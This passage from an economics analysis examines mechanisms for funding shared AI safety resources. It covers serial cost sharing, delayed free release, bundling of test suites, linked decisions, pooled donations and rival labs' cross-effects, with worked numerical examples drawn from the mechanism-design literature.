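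Theory gives good reasons to choose this rule if the organiser has to treat similar labs alike. Dobzinski, Mehta and colleagues prove in *Is Shapley cost sharing optimal?* that it has the smallest worst-case loss of any rule without lotteries that balances the budget, makes honesty the best strategy and treats equals equally. The rule is harder to defend without the equal-treatment requirement. Massó, Nicolò and colleagues (2015) show in *On cost sharing in the provision of a binary and excludable public good* that with three or more participants, modified versions of equal sharing have a smaller worst-case loss, unless the rule must also meet one of two fairness conditions.

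The rule can still often fail to get the suite built. The table shows how often it succeeds when the suite costs 2.6 per lab and each lab is equally likely to value the suite at 5 or 2. A lab that values it at 2 always refuses to pay 2.6, so the labs that value it at 5 have to cover the whole cost. The last column repeats the figures for the best voluntary scheme that gives every lab access, assuming that the project stops if any lab refuses to join.

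| Labs | High-valuation labs needed for serial cost sharing | Chance that serial cost sharing succeeds | Chance under the best scheme with access for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 25% | 75% |
| 3 | 2 | 50% | 78% |
| 10 | 6 | 38% | 62% |
| 100 | 52 | 38% | 6% |

Serial cost sharing is simple, but it sacrifices a lot of performance in small groups. It does much better when the cost is fixed. With a fixed cost of 7.8, the first price for each of four labs is 1.95, which even the low-valuation labs accept.

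### Paying to see it first

Serial cost sharing leaves non-payers with nothing, even after the suite exists. Guo, Yang and Babar (2020), in *Cost Sharing Security Information with Minimal Release Delay*, suggest making them wait instead. In their example, a group of firms buys the details of a new software flaw from whoever found it. Those that pay can defend themselves immediately, and everyone else gets the details free later. They assume that the information loses value steadily over its useful life, so a firm that receives it halfway through gets half the value.

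Suppose the details cost 1 and four firms value them at 0.9, 0.8, 0.26 and 0.26. If the free release comes 70% of the way through their useful life, immediate access is worth 0.63, 0.56, 0.18 and 0.18 to the firms. The first two firms pay 0.5 each and the others wait. The organiser could bring the free release forward to 62.5%, which would make early access worth exactly 0.5 to the second firm. If the release came any earlier, nobody would pay.

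Firms can manipulate a rule that collects their valuations and picks the earliest date that works. If the second firm claims a valuation of 0.26, the date moves to about 96%. All four firms then pay 0.25 to avoid the long wait, which halves the second firm's payment. The earliest workable date also isn't always the best one. In this case, ordinary serial cost sharing would give all four firms immediate access for 0.25 each.

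To prevent the manipulation, Guo, Yang and Babar randomly assign firms to two groups and work out the earliest workable date for each. Each group then uses the other's date, so a firm's report doesn't affect how long it would have to wait. The group whose own date was earlier now faces the later one, so enough of its members pay to cover the cost. The other group's new date is too early to make anyone pay, so its members wait until then.

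They prove that the longest wait, averaged over the coin tosses, is at most four times what it would be if firms reported honestly and the organiser picked the earliest workable date. The total wait is at most eight times what it would be under that honest benchmark. Both results assume that no firm values the information at more than its full cost. The first also assumes that at least one firm waits under the benchmark, and the second assumes that at least half do.

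A factor of four is not very reassuring when the longest possible wait is the whole useful life. In calculations with ten firms whose valuations cluster around half the cost, the longest wait averages 54% of the useful life under the coin-toss rule and 15% under serial cost sharing. (A firm that never gets the information counts as waiting 100%.)

A later version, in *Cost Sharing Public Project with Minimum Release Delay* (Guo, Goel and colleagues, 2023), does better in large groups. It fixes the free-release date in advance and uses serial cost sharing to sell access before then. A firm gets the free period only if the others would have covered the cost without it, so it can't get free access by overstating its valuation to save a failing project. With 500 firms and evenly spread valuations, the longest wait averages about 1% of the useful life, compared with 63% under serial cost sharing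 alone. But with three firms, both average 70.5%, and with five, the new rule only cuts the average from 67.8% to 66.2%. This suggests the rule would help a handful of AI labs little, although the gain is larger when valuations are more polarised.

Delay can also replace the lottery in the best voluntary scheme. If the suite costs 2.2 per lab, low-valuation labs could pay 1.2 for access that starts 40% of the way through its useful life, and high-valuation labs would still pay 3.2 for immediate access. If late access had to be free, high-valuation labs would have to pay 4.4 each, which they would do only if non-payers waited for 88% of the useful life. The net gain per lab would fall from 0.9 to 0.42. A small charge for late access therefore more than halves the wait, but it excludes labs that won't pay anything.

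Delayed free release suits incident warnings better than test questions. Publishing a warning is harmless if everyone has fixed the problem, but published test questions can end up in training data. A warning may lose most of its value within days, much faster than the steady decline in the model. In that case, even a short delay could persuade labs to pay, but the free copy would arrive too late to help much.

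### When exclusion harms the public

All these models count only what access is worth to the participants. Dearden's 1997 paper, for example, assumes that nobody's benefit depends on who else takes part. This is a poor assumption for safety resources, because a lab without access to a virology test could release a dangerous AI model and harm people who had no say in the pricing. Admitting a lab that values access at only 2 is therefore worth 2 plus the benefit to everyone else.

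Fees also exclude the labs least willing to pay, and willingness to pay is a bad guide to risk. A lab may not want to pay for a test because its models are harmless, because it already has good tests, because it is short of money, or because it would rather not know what the test would find. Excluding a lab does little damage if its models are harmless, but could do a lot if the lab is avoiding the results.

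How much this counts against fees depends on what would happen without them. If a suite costs 2.2 per lab and access is open, a large group will pay only about 2 per lab, so no lab would have the test. With fees and exclusion, all the high-valuation labs and 60% of the others have it, which is better for the public than nothing. But an outside subsidy of 0.2 per lab, or 9% of the cost, would let the organiser charge everyone 2 and exclude nobody. The wider access would be worth an extra 0.4 per lab to the labs, before counting any benefit to the public. At a cost of 2.6, the necessary subsidy rises to 0.6 per lab, for a suite with a net benefit to the labs of 0.9. The danger to the public is therefore a better argument for adding outside money than for giving up fees.

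Guo, Yang and Babar release the information to everyone partly for this reason. They want to protect as many users as possible, and extra copies cost nothing. They also cite Kannan and Telang's warning that a commercial seller of information on software flaws has an incentive to leak a flaw, because attacks on non-subscribers make a subscription more attractive.

A non-profit organiser has the opposite problem. It may be unwilling to withhold an urgent warning from a lab that hasn't paid, and labs that expect this have less reason to pay. It could send the urgent facts to every lab immediately and charge for the detailed analysis and tools. Producing two versions may cost more, but it can still be worthwhile. In the model in *Optimal provision of a public good with costly exclusion* (Gravel and Poitevin, 2019), people want the same good but differ in what they can afford, and the authority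 has to pay in full for each version. When the authority has imperfect information, the best arrangement still often includes offering different amounts.

Subsidizing a test or offering a free version doesn't help if a lab would rather not know what the test might find, because the lab can still decline to run it.

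## Theory: selling access as a bundle

As before, each lab values the suite at either $5 million or $2 million. In a large group, fees can raise at most $2.5 million per lab, so excluding labs that don't pay is not enough to fund a suite that costs $2.6 million per lab. An organiser with a second resource to offer may be able to pay for both by selling them together.

Bundling is easiest when labs have opposite needs. Suppose half the labs value a biology test at 5 and a hacking test at 2, and the other half value them the other way round. If the organiser sells the tests separately, the best price for each is 5. Only half the labs buy at that price, so each test earns an average of 2.5 per lab. But the pair is worth 7 to every lab, so the organiser can sell it to all of them for 7, or 3.5 per test. Every lab then gets both tests, and the organiser doesn't need to know which labs value which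 test more.

*Pure bundling* means selling only the whole package, and *mixed bundling* means selling the package and its parts. The *break-even cost* is the highest cost per lab that payments can cover under a given way of selling access. In this example, bundling raises it from 2.5 to 3.5 per test. In 1963, George Stigler explained that bundling can work when buyers have opposite tastes, as Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1999) recount in *Bundling Information Goods*. Labs' needs are unlikely to be so neatly opposed, but bundling can also work when the value a lab places on one resource is unrelated to the value it places on another.

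### Fang and Norman's model

Fang and Norman worked out the best scheme for several excludable public goods in a 2008 working paper, published in 2010. There are *M* goods, and each user values each good at either *h* or *l*. A user values a package at the sum of their values for the goods in it. Each good costs *c* per participant, and building one doesn't make the others cheaper. Valuations are independent across users, but one user's valuations of different goods may be related. The organiser wants to maximise total benefit, subject to incentive compatibility, the participation constraint and budget balance.

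To find out how much money the goods can raise, suppose the organiser has already built all of them and picks a threshold *m*. Labs with at least *m* high valuations buy the whole package. Its price is *mh* + (*M* − *m*)*l*, which is what the package is worth to a lab with exactly *m* high valuations. The other labs buy only the goods they value highly, at *h* each. If *b*ⱼ is the share of labs with exactly *j* high valuations, the revenue per lab is

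*R*(*m*) = (*b*ₘ + … + *b*_M) × [*mh* + (*M* − *m*)*l*] + *h* × [1*b*₁ + 2*b*₂ + … + (*m* − 1)*b*ₘ₋₁].

The total cost per lab is *Mc*. Fang and Norman prove that as the group grows, the probability that each good is provided approaches one if the largest *R*(*m*) exceeds *Mc*, and zero if it is smaller. This holds under a condition on how a lab's valuations are related, which independent valuations always satisfy. The test is simple because one lab's report has almost no influence on what a large group builds, so the organiser can decide in advance, knowing roughly how many labs of each type there will be.

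If the goods can pay for themselves, the organiser uses the lowest threshold, *m*\*, at which *R*(*m*) exceeds the cost. Access then works as follows.

- A lab with at least *m*\* high valuations gets everything.
- A lab with exactly *m*\* − 1 gets the goods it values highly, and gets the others with probability [*R*(*m*\*) − *Mc*] / [*R*(*m*\*) − *R*(*m*\* − 1)].
- A lab with fewer gets only the goods it values highly.

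Every lab gets all the goods it values highly. Whether it also gets a good it values at *l* depends on how many other goods it values highly, which may seem unfair. This is because giving every good to labs with *m* high valuations brings in an extra (*M* − *m*)*l* from each of them, but lowers the package price by *h* − *l* for every lab with more than *m* high valuations. When *m* is high, few labs are above it, so little revenue is lost.

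### Two resources

Suppose there are two tests, and each lab is equally likely to value a test at 5 or 2, regardless of how it values the other. A quarter of the labs then value both tests at 2, half value one at 5 and the other at 2, and a quarter value both at 5. The organiser can sell access in three ways.

- Sell the pair to everyone for 4, which raises *R*(0) = 4 per lab.
- Sell the pair for 7 to every lab with at least one high valuation. Three-quarters of the labs buy it, so *R*(1) = 5.25.
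- Sell each test for 5 to the labs that value it highly, so *R*(2) = 5.

The package raises the break-even cost from 2.5 to 2.625 per test. That is a small increase, but at a cost of 2.6 it makes all the difference in a large group. The two tests cost 5.2 per lab, which the package can just cover, so the provision probability goes from zero to one. (At one point the working paper compares the revenue from both goods with *c*, but the correct comparison is with 2*c*.)

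Bundling also helps when each test could be funded separately. If each test costs 2.2 per lab, the best separate scheme gives a lab that values a test at 2 only a 60% chance of using it. With a package, the organiser needs 4.4 per lab and could raise 5.25, so it can admit some of the labs that value both tests at 2. Under the formula, each of these labs has a 68% chance of access.

Labs with two low valuations pay 2.72 on average, which is 68% of the 4 that the pair of tests is worth to them. A lab with one high valuation could gain 2.04 on average by pretending to be one of them, so it will pay at most 4.96 for guaranteed access to both tests. Labs with two high valuations pay the same price and gain more. Three-quarters of the labs pay 4.96 and the rest pay 2.72 on average, so the average payment across all labs is exactly 4.4.

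A lab that values one test at 2 has an even chance of valuing the other at 5. If it does, it always gets access. Otherwise, it gets access 68% of the time. Its overall chance of access is therefore 84%, compared with 60% under separate sale.

### Why a bigger package works better

As the number of goods grows, fewer labs place a low value on nearly all of them. The table shows the highest revenue per good an organiser can raise when valuations are independent and equally likely to be high or low. It also gives the package price that raises this revenue and how many labs buy the package at that price. With five or more goods, labs that don't buy the package buy single goods at 5 each.

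| Goods | Break-even cost per good | Package price per good | Labs that buy the whole package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.625 | 3.5 | 75% |
| 5 | 2.76 | 3.2 | 81% |
| 10 | 2.87 | 3.2 | 83% |
| 20 | 2.99 | 3.2 | 87% |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.29 | 93% |

The break-even cost slowly approaches 3.5, the average valuation, as the bundle grows. In this example, it is 2.625 for both two and three goods. A resource that costs 3 per lab is well worth building, but even a bundle of twenty such resources would fall just short of covering its cost.

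Bakos and Brynjolfsson explain why large bundles sell well. A lab's average valuation across many goods varies less than its valuation of a single good, because high and low valuations tend to cancel out. With one good, a lab's valuation is always 1.5 above or below the average of 3.5. With ten goods, 89% of labs have an average valuation between 2.9 and 4.1 per good. The organiser can then set a price a little below 3.5 per good and expect most labs to pay it, without knowing which goods each lab values most.

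At a cost of 2.6, the best scheme for ten goods has a threshold of three high valuations. About 94.5% of labs have at least three and get all ten goods. The 4.4% with exactly two get those two goods and have an 89% chance of each of the other eight. The remaining 1.1% get one good or none. Overall, a lab has a 97% chance of access to a good that it values at 2, compared with 52% in the two-good package and zero under separate sale, because nothing gets built.

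The next table compares the average net gain per lab for each good. If the organiser could make every lab pay an equal share, the net gain would be 1.3 at a cost of 2.2 and 0.9 at a cost of 2.6.

| Cost per good | Way of selling access | Access to a good valued at 2 | Net gain per good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Separately | 60% | 0.9 |
| 2.2 | Best scheme for two goods | 84% | 1.14 |
| 2.6 | Separately | None | 0 |
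| 2.6 | Best scheme for two goods | 52% | 0.42 |
| 2.6 | Best scheme for ten goods | 97% | 0.87 |

Pure bundling is nearly as good here and much easier to run. If the organiser sold only the full set of ten goods, for 27.5, the 94.5% of labs with at least three high valuations would buy it. That would cover the cost of 26 per lab and leave a net gain of 0.76 per good. *An Efficiency Rationale for Bundling of Public Goods* (2003), the earliest version of Fang and Norman's work, shows that pure bundling comes close to the efficient outcome when there are many goods and many users.

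### Costs of serving users, and who keeps the gain

All this depends on extra users costing little or nothing to serve. A package gives labs things they hardly want, which is wasteful if each user needs support staff or security checks. Suppose two tests are already built, and serving each user of each test costs *k*. After these costs, the package priced at 7 earns 5.25 − 1.5*k* per lab, while selling the tests separately earns 5 − *k*. The package earns less if *k* is above 0.5.

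Bakos and Brynjolfsson calculate similar limits for goods whose valuations are spread evenly between zero and some maximum. Bundling two goods stops being profitable when serving a user costs more than about 14% of that maximum. For very large packages, the limit rises to about 41%. For niche goods, where 99% of users have no use for any given good, the limit for a large package is about 0.41% of the maximum.

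Even when serving users costs nothing, pure bundling can also earn less than selling the goods separately. In one of their examples, 90% of users value each good at 10 and the rest value it at 1. A seller who offers the goods separately charges 10 and earns 9 per user for each good. A bundle of two priced at 20 sells only to the 81% who value both goods at 10, so it earns 8.1 per user for each good. Mixed bundling avoids this risk because the seller can still offer the goods separately.

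The bigger worry for labs is that a profit-seeking seller may keep most of the gain. Suppose labs' valuations of each good are spread evenly between 0 and 5. If the seller sells each good separately, it charges 2.5 and half the labs buy, so the labs gain an average of 0.625 per good. If it bundles a very large number of goods, it can charge almost 2.5 per good and nearly every lab buys. The seller's revenue nearly doubles, but the labs keep almost none of the gain. Bakos and Brynjolfsson prove that this happens quite generally as goods are added, provided that valuations are independent and serving another user costs nothing.

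But a ban on bundling could be worse for the labs. In the two-test example at a cost of 2.6, a profit-seeking seller would charge 7 for the pair. The quarter of labs that value both tests highly would each gain 3, and nobody would lose. If the seller had to sell the tests separately, it wouldn't build either. Fang and Norman make the same point about competition law, although they also note that bundling makes it easier for a monopolist to take users' gains. That drawback doesn't apply to a non-profit organiser that only has to cover its costs.

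### When valuations are too closely related

Bundling relies on labs that badly want one good but not the other, since these are the labs that a package persuades to pay for both. If the labs that want a biology test are mostly the same ones that want a hacking test, there are few of them. Fang and Norman give the exact condition for two goods. If *b*₀, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the shares of labs with no, one and two high valuations, bundling helps when

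*b*₁/2 > *b*₀*b*₂ / (1 − *b*₀).

In the independent example, the left side is 0.25 and the right side is 0.083, so the condition holds. If the shares are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the left side is 0.1 and the right side is 0.267, so the condition fails. Only 60% of the labs would then pay 7 for the bundle, so it would earn 4.2 per lab, compared with 5 for separate sale.

When the condition fails, Fang and Norman prove that the best scheme for a large group is the same as selling the goods separately. The table shows how this changes the example. In every row, half the labs value each test at 5. The correlation measures how closely a lab's two valuations move together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are identical.

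| Shares with no, one and two high valuations | Correlation | Revenue from the pair at 7 | Revenue from separate sale | Access to a test valued at 2, at a cost of 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0 | 5.25 | 5 | 84% |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 5 | 73% |
| 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 5 | 60% |

The middle row shows that bundling can be useful even when it doesn't raise the break-even cost. Separate sale could raise slightly more money there, but at a cost of 2.2 the organiser needs only 4.4 per lab, and the bundle raises that while excluding fewer labs. With even odds, bundling improves access if the correlation is below one-third, but it raises the break-even cost only if the correlation is below one-seventh.

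Selling tests as a package can reduce access when labs' valuations of the tests are closely related. If the cost in the last row's example were 2.05 per test, both ways of selling access could cover it. Separate sale would give labs a 90% chance of using a test they value at 2. A scheme built around the package would give labs that value both tests at 2 only a 50% chance of access. Because most labs that value one test at 2 also value the other at 2, the overall chance of using a test valued at 2 would fall to 60%.

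So the case for bundling depends on how many labs want some of the resources much more than the rest. A large lab with many releases may want all of them, and a small lab may want none.

### What changes with few labs

Comparing *R*(*m*) with *Mc* works only for large groups. In a small group, one lab's report can decide whether a resource gets built, and the best scheme makes use of this. Fang and Norman (2008) note in *Toward an Efficiency Rationale for the Public Provision of Private Goods* that the best rule for a small group is much more complicated, because the decision depends on the participants' exact valuations.

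Their formulas for the best scheme can still be applied to a few labs. The table shows the results for two tests and a cost of 2.6 per lab, assuming that valuations are independent and that the organiser can exclude labs.

| Labs | Provision probability, one test alone | Provision probability of each test, two linked | Efficient provision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 78% | 82% | 87.5% |
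| 10 | 62% | 64% | 99% |
| 100 | 38% | About 85% | Almost 100% |

Bundling two tests helps a lot when there are a hundred labs but very little when there are ten. With three labs and separate tests, the organiser has to cancel a test in a quarter of the cases where only one lab values it highly. If the tests are linked, it has to cancel only when the other two labs place a low value on both tests, and then about 62% of the time. These cases are rarer, so fewer worthwhile tests are lost. Linking the tests gives a lab that wants the hacking test a reason to admit it, because claiming to want neither test would put both at risk.

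Like the results for a single good, these results assume that the total cost grows with the size of the group. If most of the cost is fixed, charging each member an equal share and excluding those who don't pay may be enough without bundling.

### Unequal, overlapping and rival resources

Fang and Norman assume that all the goods cost the same and are equally likely to appeal to users. Real packages would mix cheap and expensive resources. Suppose one test costs 2.2 per lab and another costs 2.8. If they are sold separately in a large group, only the first can bring in enough to cover its cost. Together they cost 5 per lab and the package brings in 5.25, which covers both.

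But if the second test costs 3.2, the total is 5.4 and the package can't cover its cost. The second test is still worth building, since its average valuation is 3.5. An organiser that sold the tests only as a pair would then build neither, although the first could have covered its own cost. The organiser therefore has to choose carefully which tests to bundle, as well as what to charge.

Adding up valuations is also a simplification. A lab may get more from a test suite if it can read incident reports that explain which failures to look for, but two virology tests are probably worth less together than the sum of their separate values. Fang and Norman warn that goods being more useful together is not in itself a reason to bundle them, because users who want both can buy both. Bakos and Brynjolfsson allow valuations to change as a package grows, but they assume that adding a good never reduces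 the value of the whole. That assumption is reasonable if labs can ignore the tests they don't want, but it would be wrong if membership obliged them to run every test and publish the results.

Red-teamers' hours are a private good, so they don't fit the main model. In their paper on private goods, Fang and Norman study one excludable public good alongside one private good. If an organiser prices the two goods separately, it does best by charging more for the private good than it costs to supply and putting the difference towards the public good. The organiser can do better by letting the price of the private good depend on whether the buyer also takes the public good. Fang and Norman prove that this always raises total benefit when valuations of the two goods are independent.

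An organiser could charge labs one price for a red-team week, another for a test suite and a third for both. This works only if labs can't resell the cheaper version. A red-team week is hard to resell because the testers have to work on a particular model. But the theoretical result is for a very large population. The organiser must also be the one selling the red-team weeks, because labs won't pay the extra charge if they can hire the same testers directly at cost.

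### Many decisions instead of many labs

Another branch of the theory relies on having many decisions rather than many users. Even a handful of labs may face dozens of decisions over the years about which tests to build, update or drop. Fang and Norman (2005), in *Overcoming Participation Constraints*, show that linking enough independent decisions can bring a group close to the efficient outcome while leaving every participant free to refuse. They combine Groves payments with a vote in which anyone can veto the whole set.

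A simple version with three labs shows why this works. The labs consider several unrelated resources, each costing 7.8, and agree to build every resource that at least one of them values at 5. All three labs pay an equal share of 2.6 for each resource built. Once a lab knows its own valuations, it can veto the whole programme but can't drop individual resources.

A lab gains 2.4 from each resource it values at 5. When it values a resource at 2, it loses 0.6 if the others want that resource, or 0.45 on average. With one resource, a lab that values it at 2 vetoes the programme, so the programme survives only if all three labs want the resource. With ten resources, a lab vetoes the programme only if it values at most one of them highly, which happens about 1% of the time.

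| Resources in the programme | Chance that no lab uses its veto |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12.5% |
| 2 | 42% |
| 5 | 91% |
| 10 | 97% |

In this example no lab gains by lying, because at a price of 2.6, labs that value a resource at 5 want it built and labs that value it at 2 don't. With other numbers, the organiser would need to add Groves payments. The all-or-nothing choice is the important step, because it makes labs weigh their losses on some resources against their gains on others.

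The example uses no exclusion beyond the veto, so the resources could be open to everyone once built. But the veto has to be real, and two labs that both want a resource may build it without the third, as with a single open resource.

Linking can also work without money. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) gives an example in which two people have to choose together between two options, and each cares about the choice either mildly or strongly. If they disagree, it would be best to go with the one who cares more, but both would claim to care strongly. With two such decisions, each person can instead say which matters more to them. Exaggerating about one decision then means giving up influence over the other.

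When a group has many decisions to make, Jackson and Sonnenschein's method gives each participant a quota for each possible answer. If a lab is known to value half of all proposed tests highly, it must report a high valuation for exactly half of them. The group then acts on the reports as if they were true. A lab that swaps a true high valuation for a false one gives up influence over a test it values highly to gain influence over one it values less. The method depends on the group's decision rule being efficient, since otherwise participants might gain by swapping their answers.

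They prove that as the number of linked decisions grows, every equilibrium gives participants close to the benefits they would get if everyone's preferences were known. Whatever the others do, a participant can secure this by reporting as honestly as the quota allows, and groups that lie together gain almost nothing. The method can also run over time, with each lab using up its high reports as decisions arise, provided it cares enough about later decisions to save some for them.

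The quota forces some false reports, because a lab's true valuations rarely match it exactly. With even odds and ten decisions, a lab would have to misreport 1.2 of them on average, or 12%. With a hundred decisions, the share falls to 4%. Jackson and Sonnenschein find that the share of errors falls at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of decisions, so halving it takes about four times as many decisions.

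Setting the right quota is hard in practice. If a lab values 70% of the tests highly but its quota is 50%, it has to understate its interest in 20% of the tests. Linking more decisions doesn't fix this. In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) put limits on the errors that come from a wrong estimate by the organiser and from linking only a finite number of decisions. They also show that quotas still work when participants hold different beliefs about one another.

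Participation again has to be all or nothing. Jackson and Sonnenschein give the example of a seller who would trade 500 objects under their scheme and values every one of them highly. This seller would lose by taking part and must be free to leave, but such a case becomes very unlikely as the number of objects grows. They warn that their result no longer holds if participants can choose separately for each decision whether to take part.

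Both results require a participant's valuations to be independent across decisions. But a lab that already has good tests of its own may have little use for any of the resources on offer. If a quarter of labs are like this, a group of three will include at least one 58% of the time, and that lab will veto a ten-resource programme just as it would veto a single resource.

### Pooling donations is different

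A common fund for several safety resources works differently from selling access as a bundle if labs can use the resources without contributing. *A Case for Bundling Public Goods Contributions* (Ghosh, Karaivanov and Oak, 2007) studies voluntary contributions to a pool that pays for two goods open to everyone. It finds that pooling raises joint welfare if contributors have the same preferences or very unequal incomes. If preferences differ and incomes are similar, pooling can reduce total contributions and may leave the group worse off.

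Bundling has a drawback, because part of each lab's contribution goes to things that lab doesn't care about. Suppose lab A wants only biology tests and lab B wants only hacking tests. Spending *x* on the tests a lab wants is worth 4√*x* to that lab. With separate funds, each lab contributes 4 and gets a benefit of 8, so their joint net gain is 8.

Now suppose the labs give to a pool that splits the money equally between the two kinds of test. Each extra dollar puts only 50 cents into the tests the contributor wants, so the labs stop giving when the pool reaches 2. Each kind of test gets 1 and is worth 4 to the lab that wants it. Total contributions fall from 8 to 2, and the joint net gain falls from 8 to 6.

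If lab B has no money to contribute, a pool does better than separate funds instead. With separate funds, lab A spends 4 on biology tests for a net gain of 4, and lab B gets nothing. With a pool, lab A contributes 2 for a net gain of 2, and lab B gets hacking tests worth 4 to it. The joint net gain rises from 4 to 6 even though contributions halve. Ghosh and colleagues also find that pooling can raise welfare while total contributions fall. But lab A gains less than it would with separate funds, so it would have to be persuaded to use the pool.

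## Theory: when the users are rivals

In the theory so far, each lab cares only about its own access. Fang and Norman, for example, assume that one user of a good loses nothing when others use it too. But AI labs compete for customers, so each has a stake in what its rivals can use. The *cross-effect* is the gain or loss to one lab when a rival gets access. It is negative if a test suite helps the rival win business, and positive if the suite stops the rival from causing an accident that would bring lawsuits or bans on the whole industry. The same suite can do both, so the sign of the cross-effect depends on which effect is larger.

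Suppose access to a suite is directly worth $3 million to each of three labs, and each rival that gets access adds *e* million dollars to a lab's benefit. These figures are invented for illustration, and all three labs know them.

### When a safer rival helps everyone

If *e* is +1 and all three labs have the suite, each gets 3 directly and 2 from its safer rivals. The suite is then worth 5 to each lab and costs 3.5 per lab, so it is worth building. But a lab without access still gets 2 from its rivals' access. Paying raises its benefit from 2 to 5, so it will pay at most 3. Fees can therefore raise at most 9, which is less than the suite's total cost of 10.5.

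Excluding non-payers solved this problem when labs cared only about their own access, but it doesn't here, because nobody can exclude a lab from the benefit of having safer rivals. The gap between what the suite is worth to each lab and what an access fee can collect from it also grows with the number of labs. With ten labs, the suite would be worth 12 to each, but the fee could still collect only 3 from each.

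An all-or-nothing agreement can collect more. If the organiser cancels the suite unless all three labs sign, a lab that refuses loses the full 5, so it will pay up to 5. Whether the labs believe the threat depends on how the cost changes with the number of labs. If the suite costs 10.5 however many labs use it, two labs would have to pay 5.25 each for something worth 4 to each, so they would cancel. If it costs 3.5 for each lab that takes part, two labs would go ahead, because each still gains 0.5. The third lab then gets 2 for nothing, which is better than the 1.5 it would gain by signing, so each lab would like to be the one that stays out.

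### When a stronger rival hurts

Now suppose *e* is −1 and the suite costs 2 per lab. If all three labs have it, each gains 3 directly and loses 2 because the suite also strengthens its two rivals. Each lab therefore pays 2 for a benefit of 1, which leaves it 1 worse off than if the suite didn't exist.

All three labs pay anyway, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Access adds 3 to a lab's position whatever the others do and costs only 2, so joining is always the better choice. For example, if both rivals join, a lab loses 2 by staying out but only 1 by joining.

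| Cross-effect of each rival admitted | Worth to each lab if all have the suite | Position of a lab left out while both rivals have it | Most an access fee can collect per lab | Most an all-or-nothing agreement can collect per lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 3 | 1 |

The access fee is the same in every row, so an organiser can't tell from the fees labs will pay whether the suite makes them better off. The participation constraint still means that no lab would rather stay out, but now all three may wish that nobody had built the suite.

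The public may still gain. The labs lose 3 in total, so the suite is good for society if their testing prevents more than 3 of harm to outsiders. In that case the organiser should avoid an all-or-nothing agreement, because each lab would want to veto the suite and could do so alone.

### Selling to buyers who fear one another

In both examples, what a lab will pay depends on what happens if it refuses. *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* (Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti, 1996) works out how a seller can exploit this. The paper opens with Ukraine, which had 176 intercontinental missiles on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but feared who else might get them. Ukraine agreed to give up its nuclear weapons, and in 1994 it received $350 million from the United States towards dismantling them and $550 million in other aid.

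In their model, a seller has one indivisible good, and each buyer suffers a loss that depends on which rival gets it. If a buyer refuses to take part, the seller threatens to give the good to the rival that would hurt that buyer most.

Suppose three labs each value an exclusive licence for a testing method at 3, and each would lose 2 if a rival got it. A sale would gain the buyer 3, but the other two labs would lose 4 in total. The seller does best by keeping the licence and charging each lab 2 for not selling it, which brings in 6. If each lab would lose only 1 when a rival got the licence, the buyer's gain would exceed the others' total loss of 2, and the seller would sell. The buyer would then pay 4, which is 3 for the licence and 1 to keep it from a rival, and the others would pay nothing.

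Jehiel and colleagues prove that when the seller knows all the valuations and losses, no other scheme raises more money, and the outcome is the best one for the buyers and seller taken together. When this information is private, the seller may sell when keeping the good would be better for them all, or keep it when a sale would be better. In their example with two buyers, valuations and losses are each spread evenly between 0 and 1. The seller's best scheme charges every buyer at least 1/8 and sells only if one of them values the good at more than 3/4, so no sale takes place 56% of the time. Revenue averages about 1.11, compared with 0.42 if buyers didn't fear each other.

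The same threat works for a test suite in the example where *e* is −1, even though every lab can have a copy, which isn't true of a missile. An organiser could tell each lab that if it doesn't pay 2, its two rivals will get the suite and it won't. All three would pay, and the organiser would collect 6 without building anything. Selling access to all three for 3 each would leave 3 after costs. A profit-seeking owner of a safety test could therefore earn more by withholding it.

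This depends on labs believing the threat, and Jehiel and colleagues assume that the seller can commit to it. They also note that when cross-effects are positive, the good resembles a public good and labs again have a reason to free ride. The most effective threat is then to leave a lab that refuses with as little as possible, which in the first example means cancelling the suite.

### Firms that share security information

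The formal research that comes closest to studying an incident database is about computer security. The US federal government encouraged companies in the same industry to set up centres for sharing information about attacks, and two groups of economists studied whether competing firms would use them.

In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003) model two firms that each spend money on security and share a fraction of what they learn. They assume that a breach at one firm has no effect on the other's profits. A firm that gained from its rival's breaches would already have a reason not to share, and they wanted to find subtler obstacles to sharing.

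Suppose two firms would each spend 10 on protection if they acted alone. They agree to share half of what they learn, and a dollar's worth of shared information protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. Each firm then spends 6.67 and gets the equivalent of 3.33 from the other, so both have the same protection as before for a third less money.

Gordon and colleagues prove that sharing information never raises either firm's security spending and always lowers its total expected cost, but that security can get better or worse. In one of their examples, a firm that receives shared information cuts its own spending from 1.70 to 1.56, and its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is better off because it saves more than the extra risk costs it. Its customers might be worse off, since the model doesn't count their losses.

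Neither firm will keep to the agreement voluntarily. If the first firm stops sharing, the second has to spend the full 10 on its own security, which gives it more to pass on. The first firm then needs to spend only 5. It has saved 1.67 by breaking the agreement, and the second firm has the same temptation. Gordon and colleagues conclude that the only equilibrium is for neither to share. (Strictly, a firm that receives nothing loses nothing by sharing in this model, so the result needs sharing to have at least a small cost.)

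The proposed remedy gives each firm a stake in the other's security. The sharing organisation charges each firm for the other's losses from breaches, minus a fixed allowance equal to the expected losses if both firms behaved ideally. Each firm then has as much reason to protect the other as itself, and if both do behave ideally, the charges average zero. The organisation has to verify the losses and know how spending affects the chance of a breach. This would be hard with AI labs, and no lab could afford the charge after a catastrophe.

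*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) reaches a more hopeful result by putting competition back into the model. Two firms that sell similar products first choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. Sharing can hurt the firm that does it, because news of its breaches may leak and drive customers away. But sharing also makes customers more confident in the other firm.

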